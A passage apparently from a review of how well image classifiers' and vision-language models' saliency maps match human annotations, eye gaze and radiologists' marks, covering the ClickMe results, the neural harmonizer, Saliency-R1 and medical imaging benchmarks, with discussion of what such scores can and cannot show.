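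All these scores are low. As a control, the team averaged all the ClickMe annotations into a single map, which is brightest near the middle, and scored it against the individual annotations. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this map.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) describe the same gap widening in a more recent collection of networks. The network that best matched ClickMe was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, meaning its training images included tiny changes designed to fool it. Its maps captured about half of the variation in people's annotations. Agreement with people dropped steeply among networks more accurate than this one. Linsley and colleagues think the most accurate networks exploit features people do not use, such as background textures.

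That is one possible reason for the trend. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* considers whether networks have become better than people at the task, but finds it equally likely that some of their progress comes from shortcuts in ImageNet. The two explanations have opposite implications for a developer, but the alignment score is the same under both.

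### How much of the trend comes from the maps?

The study of 84 networks used gradient maps because they are quick to compute and need no settings that vary from network to network. This makes the comparison consistent, but the maps may suit some networks better than others.

Bang and colleagues found evidence of this when they scored 195 ImageNet classifiers. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. Their gradient maps often highlight rectangular blocks, because transformers cut the image into patches, and these blocks may explain some of the low agreement. They can't explain the whole trend, since ConvNext is a convolutional network.

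Adversarial training may distort the comparison in the other direction. Part of the adversarially trained ResNet-50's lead may come from tidier gradients, since Nielsen and colleagues found that such training can make the maps look better without making a network more explainable.

In Morrison, Mehra and Perer, in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, a change of attribution method was enough to reorder the networks. The study compared four networks with the annotations that Mohseni and colleagues had collected for 100 ImageNet photographs. These are the average values of intersection over union:

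| Network | Type | With XRAI | With Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.221 | 0.189 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.079 | 0.264 |

In work they call preliminary, Morrison and colleagues found that Swin was the least human-like network according to XRAI and the most human-like according to Grad-CAM. The network, photographs and annotations were the same both times, so at least one of the two rankings misrepresents what the networks rely on. A developer who had tried only one method would not have noticed the problem.

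Some evidence for the widening gap does not use saliency maps. In another experiment with the same 84 networks, 199 people saw photographs in which noise covered everything except some of the parts favoured by Clicktionary players. They had 550 milliseconds to view each picture and say whether it contained an animal. The networks classified the same pictures, and the team compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of each picture became visible. More accurate networks again tended to be less like people, although the noisy pictures may have been harder for networks that had never seen such images.

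Linsley and colleagues report a similar reversal in recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. As networks improved to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, their internal activity predicted the neurons' responses better, but beyond that point the predictions got worse. Such recordings don't show which parts of a picture a network relied on, but together with the animal experiment, they make it likely that accurate networks really have become less like people. The exact ClickMe scores, and the resulting ranking of individual networks, are much less certain.

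### A comparison within one design

The networks in these comparisons differ in design, size and training data as well as accuracy. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, held the design, size and data fixed and changed only what the network had to learn. Discriminative training teaches a network to tell categories apart. Generative training teaches it which images are likely to occur at all. The team mixed the two:

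$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, r\, \mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_D$$

$\mathcal{L}_G$ is high when the network assigns a high likelihood to the training images, $\mathcal{L}_D$ is high when it assigns a high probability to the correct labels, and $r$ keeps the two on a comparable scale. Training maximizes the total. The team trained 11 versions, from purely discriminative ($\alpha = 0$) to purely generative ($\alpha = 1$).

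Agreement with ClickMe was highest at $\alpha = 0.3$. Five other comparisons with people, such as one on judging how glossy a surface is, also favoured a mixture, mostly with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.8. These do not require saliency maps, so they support the general claim that a mixture is more human-like than either extreme, but they do not confirm the value of 0.3.

The scores in this study also cannot be ranked alongside those from ordinary gradients in the earlier ones, because the maps were made differently. The networks work on a compressed code of the image rather than its pixels, so the team calculated the importance of each part of the code and used a decoder to translate these values back into an image. Even within the study, the training may have affected how tidy the maps were. Chang Ortega and colleagues describe the maps at $\alpha = 0$ as diffuse and fragmented, and those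 at 0.3 as sharper and closer to the object. Removing the regions that people marked and measuring the change in each network's output would show whether its reliance on those regions had changed as well.

### Training a model to agree with people

If agreement with people is desirable, developers can train for it. *Sparks of Explainability* gives one motive: saliency maps turned out to be of little use to people in complex cases, perhaps because the models themselves reason so differently from people. A training procedure called the neural harmonizer tries to reduce that difference. For each training photograph that has a ClickMe annotation, it works as follows:

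1. Compute the network's gradient map for the photograph.
2. Make several versions of the map and of the annotation, from full detail to a coarse blur.
3. Rescale each version to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and keep only the positive values, so that the comparison covers the most important areas.
4. Add a penalty for the difference between the map and the annotation at every level of detail.

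Leaving out a standard term that keeps the weights small, the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\| z(P_i(\text{map}))^+ - z(P_i(\text{annotation}))^+ \big\|$$

where $P_i$ produces the version at level $i$, $z$ rescales it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty raised the alignment of a vision transformer from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet also improved by 4%. The effect depends on the network. In *Adversarial alignment* (2023), versions of ConvNext Tiny reached 71% to 75% whether $\lambda$ was 1 or 10, but MaxViT Tiny reached only 45%.

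Close agreement with people is informative if the network has not been trained to produce it. After training that penalises disagreement, we would expect a good score whether or not the network relies on the right things. For example, if a classifier's cow score is the larger of its evidence from the cow (5.1) and from the grass (5.0), its gradient map lies entirely on the cow, so the penalty would change little. A network could reduce the penalty by keeping the cow evidence slightly above the grass evidence in every picture of a cow, and it would still detect cows in empty fields.

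Testing on new photographs does not solve this problem, because the gradient maps could match people's annotations there and still misrepresent what the network uses. Behaviour that the training did not reward provides better evidence, and it suggests that the procedure changed more than the maps. When people and networks had to detect animals in partly hidden photographs, the harmonized transformer used the visible parts in a way much closer to people's. Linsley and colleagues also report that harmonized networks better predict the activity of monkey neurons and respond to adversarial changes in a more human-like way.

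*Saliency-R1* applies the same idea to a vision-language model, which writes out its reasoning before answering questions about pictures. The training data include a box around the part of each picture needed to answer the question. The model produces eight responses to each question, and training favours those with higher rewards. One part of the reward is for a correct answer, another is for the right format, and a third is the relevance mass, the share of the saliency map that falls inside the box.

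| Model | Relevance mass | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Comparison model, trained without the saliency reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Saliency-R1 | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement on the pointing game also occurred in the comparison model, which was not rewarded for where its map fell. Because the training did not directly target this part of the improvement, it is better evidence than the rest that the model now uses different parts of the image.

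The extra reward seems to have affected the model's answers. A version trained with only the saliency reward averaged 0.6% lower than the full version across nine benchmarks, which grade answers and not maps. This result and the earlier test, in which noise in the foreground hurt the trained model more, make it unlikely that the reward changed only the maps. But the team calls reasoning "faithful" when the map falls inside the box, and concedes that its maps, designed for speed, may not be the most faithful available. Anyone auditing such a model should use ablation or an attribution method that was not used in its training.

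### When experts mark the disease

The case for human reference regions is strongest in medical imaging. A ClickMe player has to judge which parts of a picture are informative, and may leave out some that people use. A radiologist who outlines a nodule on a chest X-ray only has to mark where the disease is visible, without needing to know how they recognised it, and other radiologists can check the outline.

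A diagnostic model should rely on the marked region because a model that recognises a disease from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray may fail at another hospital. If a trustworthy map shows that a model ignores the disease, the developers should not use the model, however accurate it is on their test data.

The chest X-ray benchmark of Saporta and colleagues uses experts' marks on a large scale to evaluate seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, on several network designs and with two localisation scores. It also measures how well experts locate disease themselves. This matters because experts do not outline the same patch of diseased lung identically, so even a very good map would not get a perfect score.

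Grad-CAM generally did better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the human experts. The gap between Grad-CAM and the experts was largest for conditions that appear in several places, are small, or have complicated shapes. Grad-CAM also located disease better when the model was more confident.

Part of this pattern could arise even if the models relied on the disease every time. Grad-CAM starts from a coarse grid. If a nodule fills a quarter of one cell and the map highlights only that cell, the intersection over union is just 0.25. If a condition appears in three places, the radiologist marks all three, but a model that only has to classify the condition as present or absent may use just one. A faithful map would then miss two of the marked regions.

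The link with confidence is also ambiguous. The models may have been more confident when they had found the disease, or Grad-CAM may work better when the class score is high. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the model or the attribution method causes poor localisation. Their results are a good reason not to use these maps to show a doctor where the disease is, but do not establish what the models relied on.

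A good score also wouldn't show which feature the model used within the marked region. For example, a patient with a collapsed lung may already have a chest drain running through the region that the radiologist marked. A model that has learned to recognise drains could produce a map in the right place, but it would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Areas outside the marks can be relevant too. In the brain MRI study, the networks may have relied on the surrounding anatomy.

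The marks are most useful for choosing which part of an image to change. A developer can replace the marked region and measure the change in the model's output, as Han and Kim did with the heart's left ventricle, or erase the drain and leave the lung intact.

### Gaze and vision-language models

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, had people and 20 current vision-language models answer the same 960 questions about pictures. People saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the picture or both before and after it.

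A webcam recorded where 20 of the participants looked. The team compared these recordings with saliency maps from four models, made by covering random parts of the picture and tracking the score for the correct answer. Two of the models were dual encoders, which process the picture and the question separately, and two were autoregressive models, which process them together. People's gaze was more spread out before they read the question and more concentrated on relevant places after. Similarly, the dual encoders' maps were more spread out than those of the autoregressive models.

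This similarity is in how much of the picture each map covered. The team didn't check whether a model's map and people's gaze covered the same parts, so the two could be equally concentrated on opposite corners. The difference between the types of model also became less clear when the team measured 11 models with a quicker version of the maps. Two autoregressive models had the most concentrated maps, but the other nine, of both types, showed no consistent order. The team describes the comparison as preliminary and webcam gaze as coarse.

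The rest of the study compares mistakes, which requires no saliency maps. The most accurate autoregressive models tended to miss the same questions as people with unlimited viewing time, more often than their accuracy alone would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the closest matches between a model and a group of people were about 0.4. One person's agreement with the rest was 0.63 when people had read the question first and had unlimited time.

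People were right 67% of the time after a glimpse, without knowing the question beforehand, and 81% when they knew the question and had unlimited time. Anyone who claims that a model sees as people do therefore has to specify what the people knew and how long they looked. ClickMe players knew the name of the object and had several seconds to study the picture, whereas viewers in the *MAPS* experiments saw each picture for a tenth of a second, so a model could agree with one group and not the other.
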